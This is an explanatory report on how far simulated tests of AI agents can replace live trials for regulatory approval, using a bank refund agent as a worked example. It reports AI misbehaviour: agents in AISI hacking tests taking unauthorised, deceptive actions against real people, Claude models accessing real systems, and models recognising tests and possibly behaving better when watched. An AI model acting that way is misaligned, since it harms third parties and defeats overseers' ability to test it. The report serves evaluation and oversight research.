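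That is a large improvement, but it mainly shows that the sessions look real to another model, and the video models for driving showed that a realistic appearance guarantees little. It is more reassuring that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions. Still, the original session helps less when the new agent tries something the old one didn't, so the answers it gets are less realistic.

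A regulator without access to private conversations could use public ones. When Williams and colleagues repeated the test using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That would be enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to enforce a limit. The method also covers only single replies, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

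### When the tools misbehave

The coding study depended on realistic tool responses, including failures. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *When Simulation Lies*) measured what happens when a test leaves such problems out. It added 22 kinds of problems, each reported by developers from real software or documented by researchers, to 199 tasks in which a model has to call the right tool. It then compared how 21 models did with and without them.

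| Added trouble | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typing errors and rephrased requests | Less than 5 points |
| Extra tools with the same or similar functions | 10 to 20 points |
| Timeouts, refused access and other errors from tools | About 30 points |
| Misleading names, costs or response times | About 40 points |

Larger models were not consistently more robust. When a tool failed, one small model gave up in nearly half of its unsuccessful attempts and made a wrong call in the rest. When tools had misleading labels, models tended to pick one whose name sounded fast or cheap, even if its description listed a higher cost.

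All of these runs were in a test environment, so they show how sensitive models are to particular problems, not how often they fail in live use. The tool errors occurred on the first call in every affected run. If a real tool failed on 1 percent of calls, the overall success rate would drop by far less than 30 points. The models were also small or fairly old by late 2026. The ranking is still useful to a certifier with a limited budget. Spelling mistakes are easy to add to a test but seem to matter little, while failing tools and misleading labels deserve more effort.

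### Correcting many simulated runs with a few live ones

Paired runs can also reduce the number of live trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents a method called SureSim, which runs a large number of simulated trials and uses a small number of paired ones to correct them. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimated live pass rate = simulated pass rate in all runs + average (live result − simulated result) in the paired runs.

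Suppose the bank runs 10,000 simulated cases in environment A, and the agent passes 95 percent. In the 200 paired cases from the earlier table, the live pass rate was 8 points lower than the simulated one, so the estimated live pass rate is 95 − 8 = 87 percent.

The estimate's precision depends on whether the two verdicts agree case by case. In environment A, its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 1.9 percentage points. The 200 live runs alone would give 2.5 points, and the bank would need about 320 live runs to reach 1.9, so the simulation saves it roughly 120, a little over a third. In environment B, the standard error is about 3 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulation. The bank could give the simulated results less weight, but in B it would gain almost nothing from them however many it ran.

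Robot experiments agree with this arithmetic. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, SureSim's simulated runs added no precision in a setting where they correlated poorly with the real ones. Most studies of robot agents that write their own control code have no paired trials, so nobody can say how well their simulated results predict real ones.

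### Which results carry over

In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide one of the few direct comparisons of a current AI agent's performance in simulation and in a real home. They rebuilt the home in simulation and tested three systems on matching household tasks in both settings, with 30 attempts at each task. One system was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which controlled the robot by writing programs. The other two were models trained to control robots directly. Scores are out of 100.

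| System | Average on specific skills, simulated | Average on specific skills, real | Open-ended tasks, simulated | Open-ended tasks, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34.2 | 31.9 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

On specific skills, the three systems ranked in the same order in both settings. On open-ended tasks such as preparing for guests, Codex stayed first but lost almost a third of its score. The other two swapped places, but their scores were so low that this may be due to chance. InternVLA-A1.5 also lost 30 percent of its score on tests where somebody moved an object or the lighting changed.

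Simulated tests therefore seem to predict which of two clearly different agents will do better in live use more reliably than they predict an exact score. In one video-based simulator described in the survey, the scores of eight robot control systems had a correlation of 0.989 with their real-world scores. A correlation that high would help a bank choose between agents, but it can't by itself show that any of them meets a required success rate.

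The final state of a well-understood system also carries over well from simulation to live use. No light in Zhan and colleagues' home ended in the wrong state, and a bank can copy its own database software more exactly than a simulator can copy a lamp. Predictions of timing in the same home carried over badly, as did success rates that depended on how customers behave. Forecasts of bad behaviour in chat fall in between. They were usually close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI, but were occasionally far off, with no warning.

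This suggests that the bank should give most credit to simulated tests of whether a refund eventually reaches the right account. It should give much less to tests of whether the agent can get the facts it needs from a confused or angry customer, until paired runs at the bank show that its simulated customers' behavior predicts that of real ones. The same applies to tests of anything that has to happen within seconds, such as blocking a stolen card.

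## How far fidelity evidence carries to new agents and rare failures

Validating a flight simulator is expensive, but an airline can spread the cost over many years and thousands of pilots. The sponsor repeats some tests each year but doesn't have to validate the simulator again for each trainee.

Evidence of a flight simulator's fidelity carries over to new pilots because an aircraft responds to the movement of its controls, whoever moves them. Every pilot has the same few controls, though one who uses them in an extreme way can still take the simulator outside its validated range.

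The bank would like to reuse its fidelity evidence in the same way. Its paired runs expose real customers to an unproven agent, so it would rather not repeat them whenever a developer releases a new model. Some parts of the test environment resemble an aircraft. For example, a copy of the account database will process a refund request the same way whichever agent sends it. But customers react to what the agent writes, so they may behave differently with a new agent. The bank also measured its false clearance risk, the chance that an agent fails live on a case it passed in simulation, using cases that one agent had passed.

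### What a perfect simulated score leaves unknown

Suppose an agent fails a share *s* of cases in simulation. Let *r* be the false clearance risk and *m* the share of simulated failures that also fail live. Then

live failure rate = (1 − *s*) × *r* + *s* × *m*.

In environment A from the earlier example, the agent failed 12 of 200 cases in simulation, so *s* is 6 percent. All 12 also failed live, so *m* is 100 percent. Of the 188 cases that passed in simulation, 16 failed live, so *r* is 8.5 percent. The formula gives 0.94 × 8.5 + 0.06 × 100 = 14 percent, which matches the 28 live failures in 200 cases.

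If the developer fixes the 12 cases that failed in simulation and changes nothing else, the agent passes every case in simulation, but 16 of the 200 still fail live (8 percent). In environment B, fixing the 12 simulated failures would lower the live failure rate only from 14 to 13 percent, because just 2 of them also failed live.

When *s* is zero, the formula reduces to

live failure rate = *r*.

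Another million simulated runs can't lower or measure this rate, only confirm that *s* is close to zero. After 10,000 simulated runs without a failure, the bank could be 95 percent confident that *s* is below 0.03 percent, so simulated failures would add at most 0.03 percentage points to the live rate. The rest of the uncertainty is in *r*, which the bank needs paired live runs to measure.

A developer could fairly reply that simulated testing makes agents better, since it prevented 12 of the 28 live failures in environment A. A fix may also help with cases the simulator wrongly passes. For example, an agent that learns to check whether a refund has arrived may do so in situations no test covered. But the simulated score would be perfect with or without this extra benefit, so only live runs could reveal it.

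A perfect simulated score also removes the saving from SureSim, which uses a few paired runs to correct many simulated ones. In environment A, SureSim saved the bank about 120 live runs because the simulated failures helped predict which cases would fail live. If every simulated run passes, the simulated results are the same for every case, so SureSim's estimate is just the live pass rate in the paired runs.

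### The number of live runs needed

If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the bank needs enough runs to make this probability 5 percent or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Live runs needed, with no failures |
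|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure would raise the number of chats required from 30,000 to about 47,400. At 500 chats a day, even the 30,000-chat trial would take two months. If the agent's failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, about three customers would experience a failure during that trial.

If an agent already passes everything in simulation, the bank would prove just as much from these live runs without the paired simulated ones. The simulator will have been useful earlier, by finding faults and ruling out agents that were clearly not ready for customers.

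Existing paired studies are far too small to establish such low failure rates. In the smart-home experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the lights eventually reached the right state in all 240 trials. Even if the trials were independent, this rules out only failure rates above about 1.2 percent.

The right limit depends on how much harm the failure would do. For a clumsy apology, 299 live runs may be enough, and 30,000 would be hard to justify. Sending a customer's savings to a thief might justify 30,000, but a live trial of that size would also expose more customers to the risk.

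### Reusing evidence from earlier agents

The bank could reach 30,000 runs much sooner if it could count runs by earlier agents. Suppose five earlier agents have each completed 6,000 paired runs, and every case that passed in simulation also passed live. The bank can reasonably add these runs together if the new agent's false clearance risk is no higher than that of the earlier agents.

Zhan and colleagues treat a measured risk as valid only for the exact conditions that produced it, including the mix of scenarios, the timing of the check, the simulator and the site. If any of these changes, they hold that the value must be established again.

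The researchers' own experiment shows how much the agent can matter. One agent returned its result immediately after sending a command to the lights, and failed the completion check in all 32 trials because the home's software had not yet updated. Another agent took an extra turn before finishing, by which time the update had arrived. Too few of the second agent's runs followed the planned scenario for the researchers to report a failure rate. This difference in timing would not matter in a simulator where commands take effect at once.

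Applied literally, the strict rule would allow almost no reuse. It seems reasonable to relax it where the false clearances come from the environment and all the agents use that part of it in the same way. For example, if the bank's refund system sometimes loses a correctly formatted request, it will probably do so for the next agent too. The bank would still have to show several things:

- the live software and its simulated copy have not changed since the earlier runs
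- the new agent will handle the same mix of cases
- the earlier agents had similar false clearance risks despite being built differently
- the new agent takes actions that the earlier agents also took

The last condition is the hardest to meet because a learned simulator is unreliable for actions that are rare in its data, a problem Oefinger and colleagues call the *action-coverage gap*. If earlier agents always asked customers for a missing account number, the bank will know whether its simulated customers answer realistically. But if a more capable agent searches old messages for the number instead, nobody has checked how customers react to that.

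Even a few unfamiliar actions can undermine the earlier evidence. If a share *u* of the new agent's cases involves such actions, and the bank knows nothing about how those cases turn out, the highest false clearance risk it has to allow for is

(1 − *u*) × highest risk for familiar cases + *u*.

If the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for familiar cases, and the agent takes unfamiliar actions in 2 percent of cases, the overall limit rises to about 2 percent, or 200 times higher. This assumes that every unfamiliar action fails, which is unlikely, but it gives the bank a reason to use its live runs to test those actions.

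The bank could first run the new agent in simulation to find the cases where it does something new. About 1,200 live runs of those cases without a failure would show that they fail less than 0.25 percent of the time, which adds less than 1 in 20,000 to the overall failure rate. If about 60,000 failure-free runs by earlier agents showed that the familiar cases also add less than 1 in 20,000, the overall rate would be below 1 in 10,000. Confidence in that limit would be at least 90 percent, because each of the two limits it combines has a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

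The earlier evidence also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour in ChatGPT typically varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions and other settings. New tools, world events and the time of year can also change what users ask for. The researchers add that their good results across similar GPT-5 models should not be read as evidence about models with substantially new abilities.

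### Testing rare cases deliberately

Simulation is most useful for dangerous cases that seldom occur. If one chat in 5,000 comes from a thief with a stolen identity, a live trial of 30,000 chats will include about six thieves. A test environment can produce 10,000 in an afternoon. If the agent helps 3 percent of the simulated thieves, the estimated contribution to its overall failure rate is

1/5,000 × 3% = 6 failures per million chats.

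In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator tests each type of case as often as necessary, then weights the results by how common each type is in real use.

A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. To catch failures that their method would otherwise miss, Williams and colleagues suggest that the evaluator include more conversations in which bad behaviour is likely, then correct for having done so.

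However, the 3 percent figure for thieves comes from simulation. The bank would need to know how often an agent that stops a simulated thief would let a real one through. Six real thieves provide little evidence of this, because even if the agent stopped all six, the bank could rule out only failure rates above about 39 percent.

The bank could pay people to pose as thieves and try to get into dummy accounts on the live system. If 299 such attempts produced no failures, the bank could rule out a failure rate above 1 percent for this kind of attempt. But hired impostors may be less inventive than real thieves, and the bank's estimate of how common thieves are is based only on those it has caught.

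Evaluators must also think of a danger before they can sample it, although simulations of ordinary traffic sometimes reveal a failure that nobody expected. Williams and colleagues' automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found calculator hacking, which was new with that model. However, they ran the audit after the actual release, and this is a single example of a fairly common behaviour. Old conversations are also unlikely to reveal failures that depend on a tool the earlier model didn't have.

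Some failures may appear only in long runs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use by staff. Long tasks on a connected network were difficult to test in a day.

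### Agents that recognise a test

Pilots know when they are in a simulator, but this matters less than it does for an AI agent. A simulator check mostly measures skill, and knowing that the cockpit is simulated doesn't help a pilot land in a crosswind. A pilot who can fly well also has every reason to do so in a real aircraft. A regulator testing an agent also wants to know what the agent will choose to do, and the agent may follow the rules only when it recognises a test.

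Knowing that they are being tested can still distort pilots' results by removing surprise. A pilot taking a proficiency check expects an engine failure and has probably just reviewed what to do. On a routine flight after years without a problem, the same pilot first has to notice the failure and believe it. Instructors can hide the timing of an emergency, but pilots still know that one is likely. Similarly, an agent might read messages more carefully if it expects a trick.

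Many models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about each record. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

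The figures depend partly on the method. A question that works well with one model can be almost useless with another, so Li and colleagues chose the best set of questions for each model. They also measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked. An agent that can do this might still never consider the possibility during a task unless someone raises it.

There is also evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with being tested, and the model's behaviour changed in ways relevant to safety. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which Hua and colleagues made a model act more as it would in ordinary use. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness directly,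 but they don't show how large the effect would be for a particular agent at a bank.

An agent that recognises a test may behave better because it knows somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. The first possibility is worse for approval because the test then understates the live failure rate. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of cases when it thinks the customer is real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of simulated cases and mistakes no live ones for tests, its failure rate will be 0.1 percent in simulation and 1 percent live. Running more simulations would make the 0.1 percent estimate more precise but no closer to the live rate.

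*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because its outputs too often mentioned that it was being tested. A regulator could also refuse to give credit for test results when a model's outputs mention the test, but it would need another check for models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

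### Making tests look like real use

Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognize by building them from real interactions. GPT-5.2 classified simulations based on real ChatGPT conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) presented test runs that models could not reliably distinguish from real use of a coding assistant. These results are good evidence against the claim that every model will recognize every test.

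The ChatGPT result leaves a gap, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself, whereas a new model would be continuing conversations begun by an older one. Li and colleagues found that how real a conversation looks depends on which model wrote it, and that conversations written by Claude models looked the most real to every model tested. The effect remained after they replaced up to nine messages at the end. An older model's writing style could therefore be a clue that a conversation is simulated, although they did not test whether it would change a new model's behaviour.

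Using real conversations also makes it harder to test rare emergencies in large numbers, which is the main advantage of simulation. Few real chats involve thieves, so an evaluator who wants 10,000 attempted thefts has to invent most of them, and invented emergencies are more likely to look like tests. The bank could create more cases by changing a few details at a time in records of real fraud, but they would all resemble frauds it already knows about.

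### The July 2026 incident

Another way to make a test realistic is to connect it to the real internet. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this while testing seven models' hacking skills on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, some of them deceptive. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of these runs. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but avoiding harm in the most serious case depended on a person outside the institute recognising and blocking the attempt.

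The agents had internet access because AISI had deliberately provided it so that they could download tools, not because they had escaped from their technical sandbox. AISI had also switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It had accepted this risk with earlier models but did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules. These conditions differ from ordinary use, so 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave at work.

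The test had effectively become a live trial affecting people who had not agreed to take part, and nobody was supervising the agents as they acted. The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It has since begun tightening internet restrictions and introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer AISI's standard practice for these tests.

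One agent also left material online that agents in later runs found and used. The formula for the number of live runs holds only if the runs are independent, so a certifier would have to prevent this kind of contact or count the connected runs as one.

A test can also have internet access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by one outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found only three of the four cases. A certifier should therefore test the isolation directly before the agent starts work. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that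 a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

AISI later replayed the July situation without internet access, using an AI model to simulate the outside world's responses. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the information it received made clear that the target was a real person. When asked separately, it often said that continuing would cause harm. A certifier therefore can't rely on an agent's answers about what it ought to do to predict its behaviour.

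In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, newer Anthropic models took fewer unauthorised actions than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 percent of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45 percent when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the newer models' improvement was real and how much came from recognising the test.

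In 89 percent of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning included a statement that its tool responses were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 percent for the other models. AISI left Astra out of its main analysis of the July replays because it could not be confident in the results. The simulator was convincing enough for most models but not for Astra, so a bank that reuses its environment would need to check whether each new agent recognizes the simulation, as well as how it acts.

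Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers against dismissing a bad result just because the agent said it was in a simulation, since agents also say this when dealing with real people. They cite an OpenAI figure that one model showed such awareness 0.76 percent of the time in real use inside the company. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 real cases would treat about 76 as possibly simulated, so a regulator should still count what an agent does when it believes it is in a simulation.

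## Designing an approval scheme for AI agents

A regulator who has an agent's simulated test results can let them replace live trials completely, partly or not at all.

The best argument for replacing live trials entirely with simulation is that live trials are slow and put people at risk. If a trial takes three months and developers release a new model every four, companies will spend most of their time testing agents that are about to be replaced. Simulation can also test agents against thousands of frauds that would never come up in a live trial. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) come close to this position in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. They propose letting an agent start work once it passes enough simulated scenarios, although they would still monitor it afterwards.

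A regulator could reasonably give simulated tests no credit while the false clearance risk is unknown, or while the agent may be recognising the tests. A live trial need not be very dangerous if a person approves each action before it takes effect. The American College of Physicians comes close to this position on prescriptions. It is concerned by any proposal to let an AI system renew them without a physician reviewing the decision at the time, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The college was not discussing simulated tests, but a good simulated score seems unlikely to satisfy it.

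Regulators of pilots, driverless vehicles and insulin software all chose to give partial credit for simulated tests. This seems the best choice for agents too, because simulation is good at finding faults and ruling out weak agents, but only live runs can measure the failures it misses. It is also the hardest option to administer, because someone has to decide how much each simulated result should count.

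### Existing proposals

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes an *autonomy certificate*, which states how independently an agent may work with a given model, set of tools and setting. The paper defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the bank's agent would prepare a refund and ask a member of staff to approve it. At the observer level, it would pay the refund itself, and staff could only watch the logs or switch it off.

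To get a certificate, the developer gives an outside body a working agent and a documented argument that the agent stays within its claimed level. The body then runs its own private tests. Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by running it without help, then adding help until it passes a chosen share of the tasks.

The certificate would help a regulator decide how closely staff must supervise an agent. But it describes the agent's independence, not its error rate, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to compare the test tasks with the real job. The bank's agent might reach the pass mark unaided with polite simulated customers, and so appear ready for the observer level, but need help throughout the day with real ones.

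Tuan and Sanyal's gate tests agents on scenarios generated from an *ontology*, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and regulations. An agent that passes at least 95 percent of the scenarios can start work. One that passes between 80 and 95 percent needs a person's permission, and the gate blocks any agent that scores lower. Tuan and Sanyal call these thresholds illustrative because they have not calibrated them against incidents in live use. No agent in their pilot reached 95 percent.

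The proposal doesn't require anyone to validate the simulated environment against live use, so it is unclear what a 95 percent pass rate would mean. In environment A from the earlier example, the false clearance risk was 8.5 percent, and every case that failed in simulation also failed live. An agent that just reached the threshold there would have a live failure rate of

95% × 8.5% + 5% × 100% = 13%.

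The same score would correspond to a live failure rate of about 6 percent if the false clearance risk were 1 percent, but both agents would receive the same certificate.

The pilot also measured how much the tests miss. The ontology-based scenarios covered 48 percent of a checklist of 125 legal requirements, although the proposal calls for at least 95 percent. This was better than the 33 percent covered by scenarios built around invented personas, but not significantly better than the coverage of scenarios written by a model given extracts from the same material. The ontology-based tests caught only 40 percent of the faults that the researchers planted in agents, and 51 and 56 percent when two other models wrote the scenarios. An AI model judged all these results, and Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates.

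One incident in the paper is a good argument for simulated tests, though. A Vietnamese bank was trying out an agent in *shadow mode*, where it processes real cases but its decisions have no effect. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation gate then exposed the cause, a faulty setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

Under *dynamic certification*, a regulator approves specific uses in specific settings and revises those approvals as evidence arrives. A delivery drone might first be allowed to fly in an industrial park and later over quiet streets, then lose permission wherever its radio link proves unreliable. Engineers begin with models and laboratory tests, move on to closely controlled tests in real conditions, including deliberately difficult ones, and finally monitor ordinary use. They correct the model with what they learn at each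 stage, so the process includes validating the simulated environment. But the approach does not settle who should check the engineers' comparison of the model with real conditions, or what error rate is acceptable.

Medicines regulators largely avoid having to validate a simulation, because the main trials take place in patients. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the medicines approach would suit the most advanced AI systems. At its core, the approach requires testing of the product and lets the regulator block its release. This works for medicines partly because a drug is a fixed molecule, researchers know which kinds of harm to look for, and companies can't easily hide a trial. But an AI model may change at several points between its developer and its users, its possible harms are hard to list, and a regulator may never see some of the tests. Carpenter and Ezell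 think better testing and institutions might overcome these difficulties.

An agent with a narrow job avoids some of these problems. An approval for "refunds of up to $50 at this bank, with this model version and these tools" is almost as specific as an approval for a molecule, and the bank can list most of the ways a refund can go wrong. But regulators should be wary of promises to finish the testing after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Developers would have more reason to finish the tests if their approval expired without the results.

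### Live trials under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides two routes for testing a *high-risk* system on real people before its release. Such systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the bank could deploy it without using either route. The bank would still have to follow banking and consumer law and tell customers that they were dealing with an AI system.

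The first route is real-world testing outside a regulatory sandbox. The developer submits a plan to the national authority, which must approve it, although in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The trial can last up to six months and can be extended by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the trial, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This last condition would be easier to meet for refunds, which a bank can usually correct, than for messages that disclose a customer's private details.

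The second route is a regulatory sandbox. A developer who follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for harm. At the end, the authority writes a report that other authorities must take into account favourably when they assess the product. This report is the closest the Act comes to giving credit, but the Act does not specify how much other testing it can replace.

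The 2024 text of the EU AI Act required each member state to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including later dates for parts of it, so a developer should check the consolidated text before planning a trial.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is already running a staged live trial of an AI system that renews prescriptions. The state's AI office can suspend the enforcement of particular rules for a company for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. It has done this for a company called Doctronic. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which sets out three phases:

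- for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy
- for the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards
- from then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month

The AI can renew only listed drugs, and it can't change a dose or start a new treatment. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review. Doctronic remains liable for harm.

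The agreement gives no credit for simulated tests, so the first 250 patients get a physician's review however well the AI has performed elsewhere. It also requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. A later agreement on psychiatric drugs, with a company called Legion, does. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

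The first of these pass marks allows up to four disagreements in 250. With four, the state could be 95 percent confident only that the underlying disagreement rate was below about 3.6 percent. The second pass mark allows up to nine in 1,000, and with nine that limit would fall to about 1.6 percent.

Doctronic would not have met Legion's standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Either that physician or a second one agreed with 97 percent of them.

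When a physician disagrees with the AI, the AI isn't necessarily wrong. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two good physicians agree on 91 percent of cases, a third would probably also fail a test that required 98 percent agreement. A regulator needs to know how often human reviewers disagree with each other before setting a tolerance.

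The reviewing physicians work with Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and recommended immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a physician was reviewing every decision. That is a good defence of the first phase but not of the second, in which a patient may have taken the drug before a physician sees the case. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the pilot's oversight board consisted of five AI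 specialists, none of them doctors. The AI office has since formed a joint working group with the medical board. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah expanded the programme in October. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one company's AI can write a patient's first prescription for acne, with three stages of physician review. This is a bigger step than renewing a prescription, because a renewal starts from an earlier clinician's decision. The expansion also brings in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical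 pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

### The terms of an approval

An approval for an agent should list the tasks it covers, as an FAA certificate does for a simulator. The bank's approval might cover refunds of mistaken fees up to $50 for customers who write in English, and exclude address changes. A list also lets the regulator withdraw approval for one task without stopping the others, as Utah did when it removed a single drug from Doctronic's list while the pilot program continued.

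The regulator then has to decide how much credit to give. Under European rules for pilots, this depends on both the simulator's quality and the pilot's experience, and a scheme for agents could do the same. The table shows one possible version.

| Evidence available | What simulation can replace | What stays live |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has compared the test environment with the live desk | Nothing, though the bank can still use it to find faults | A rehearsal with staff posing as customers, then the full supervised stage |
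| The environment meets the minimum grades for the task, but the agent has no live record | The rehearsal | The full supervised stage |
| The environment meets the grades, paired runs support it, and an earlier version of the agent has a good live record on the same task | The rehearsal and live tests of anything the new version could not have affected | A shorter supervised stage that concentrates on what has changed |

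During the *supervised live stage*, staff would approve each of the agent's decisions before it took effect, much as a captain sits beside a pilot who is flying under supervision. Later in the stage, they would review a sample of decisions after they took effect. Utah is considering a similar long-term model for medical AI, a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. The stage should end when the agent meets a target fixed in advance. If it ends on a set date, an agent that has handled only 40 cases may pass because it had few chances to fail.

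The regulator also needs its own access to the validation data, not just the developer's summary, so that it can see discarded runs, choose cases for a second review and try scenarios the developer has never seen. Customers' messages are confidential, so the regulator's examiners might have to work inside the bank. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI developers are often reluctant to share information about their models and may not document some internal tests. Access therefore has to be a condition of approval from the beginning, while the developer still has a reason to keep good records.

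### A refund agent, worked through

Suppose the regulator will approve the bank's refund agent if a trial shows, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate of harmful errors is below 1 in 200. A harmful error might be a payment to the wrong account, a refusal to return money the bank owes, or a message that reveals another customer's details. The bank and the regulator have to agree on the definition before the trial, so that nobody can reclassify an awkward case later.

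The method from the earlier section gives the number of live cases.

| Harmful errors allowed | Supervised live cases needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 | 55% |
| 1 | about 950 | 76% |
| 2 | about 1,260 | 87% |

An agent fails the shortest trial if it makes a single error, so even one whose error rate is one-fifth of the limit would fail nearly half the time. A bank that can wait may prefer the longer trial that allows two errors.

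The bank has to choose its row of the table in advance. Suppose it starts with 600 cases and moves down a row after each error, giving up after the third. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 200 would then have about a 9 percent chance of passing, instead of the 5 percent the regulator intended. If the regulator wants to allow extensions, it should require more cases at each step.

The bank could give the agent 30 randomly chosen refund requests a day and leave the rest to staff, so that 600 cases would take 20 working days. The agent could work much faster, but a two-day trial would cover only those days' customers. Staff must approve each refund before the bank pays it. If they stop a wrong payment, it still counts as the agent's error, because otherwise careful staff would make a bad agent look safe.

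The bank can use simulation to decide whether this trial is worth starting. If the agent makes harmful errors in 1 percent of simulated cases and has the same error rate in live cases, it has only about a 0.2 percent chance of completing 600 live cases without a harmful error. Staff would have to catch about six errors to confirm what the bank already suspected, so the bank should send the agent back to its developer.

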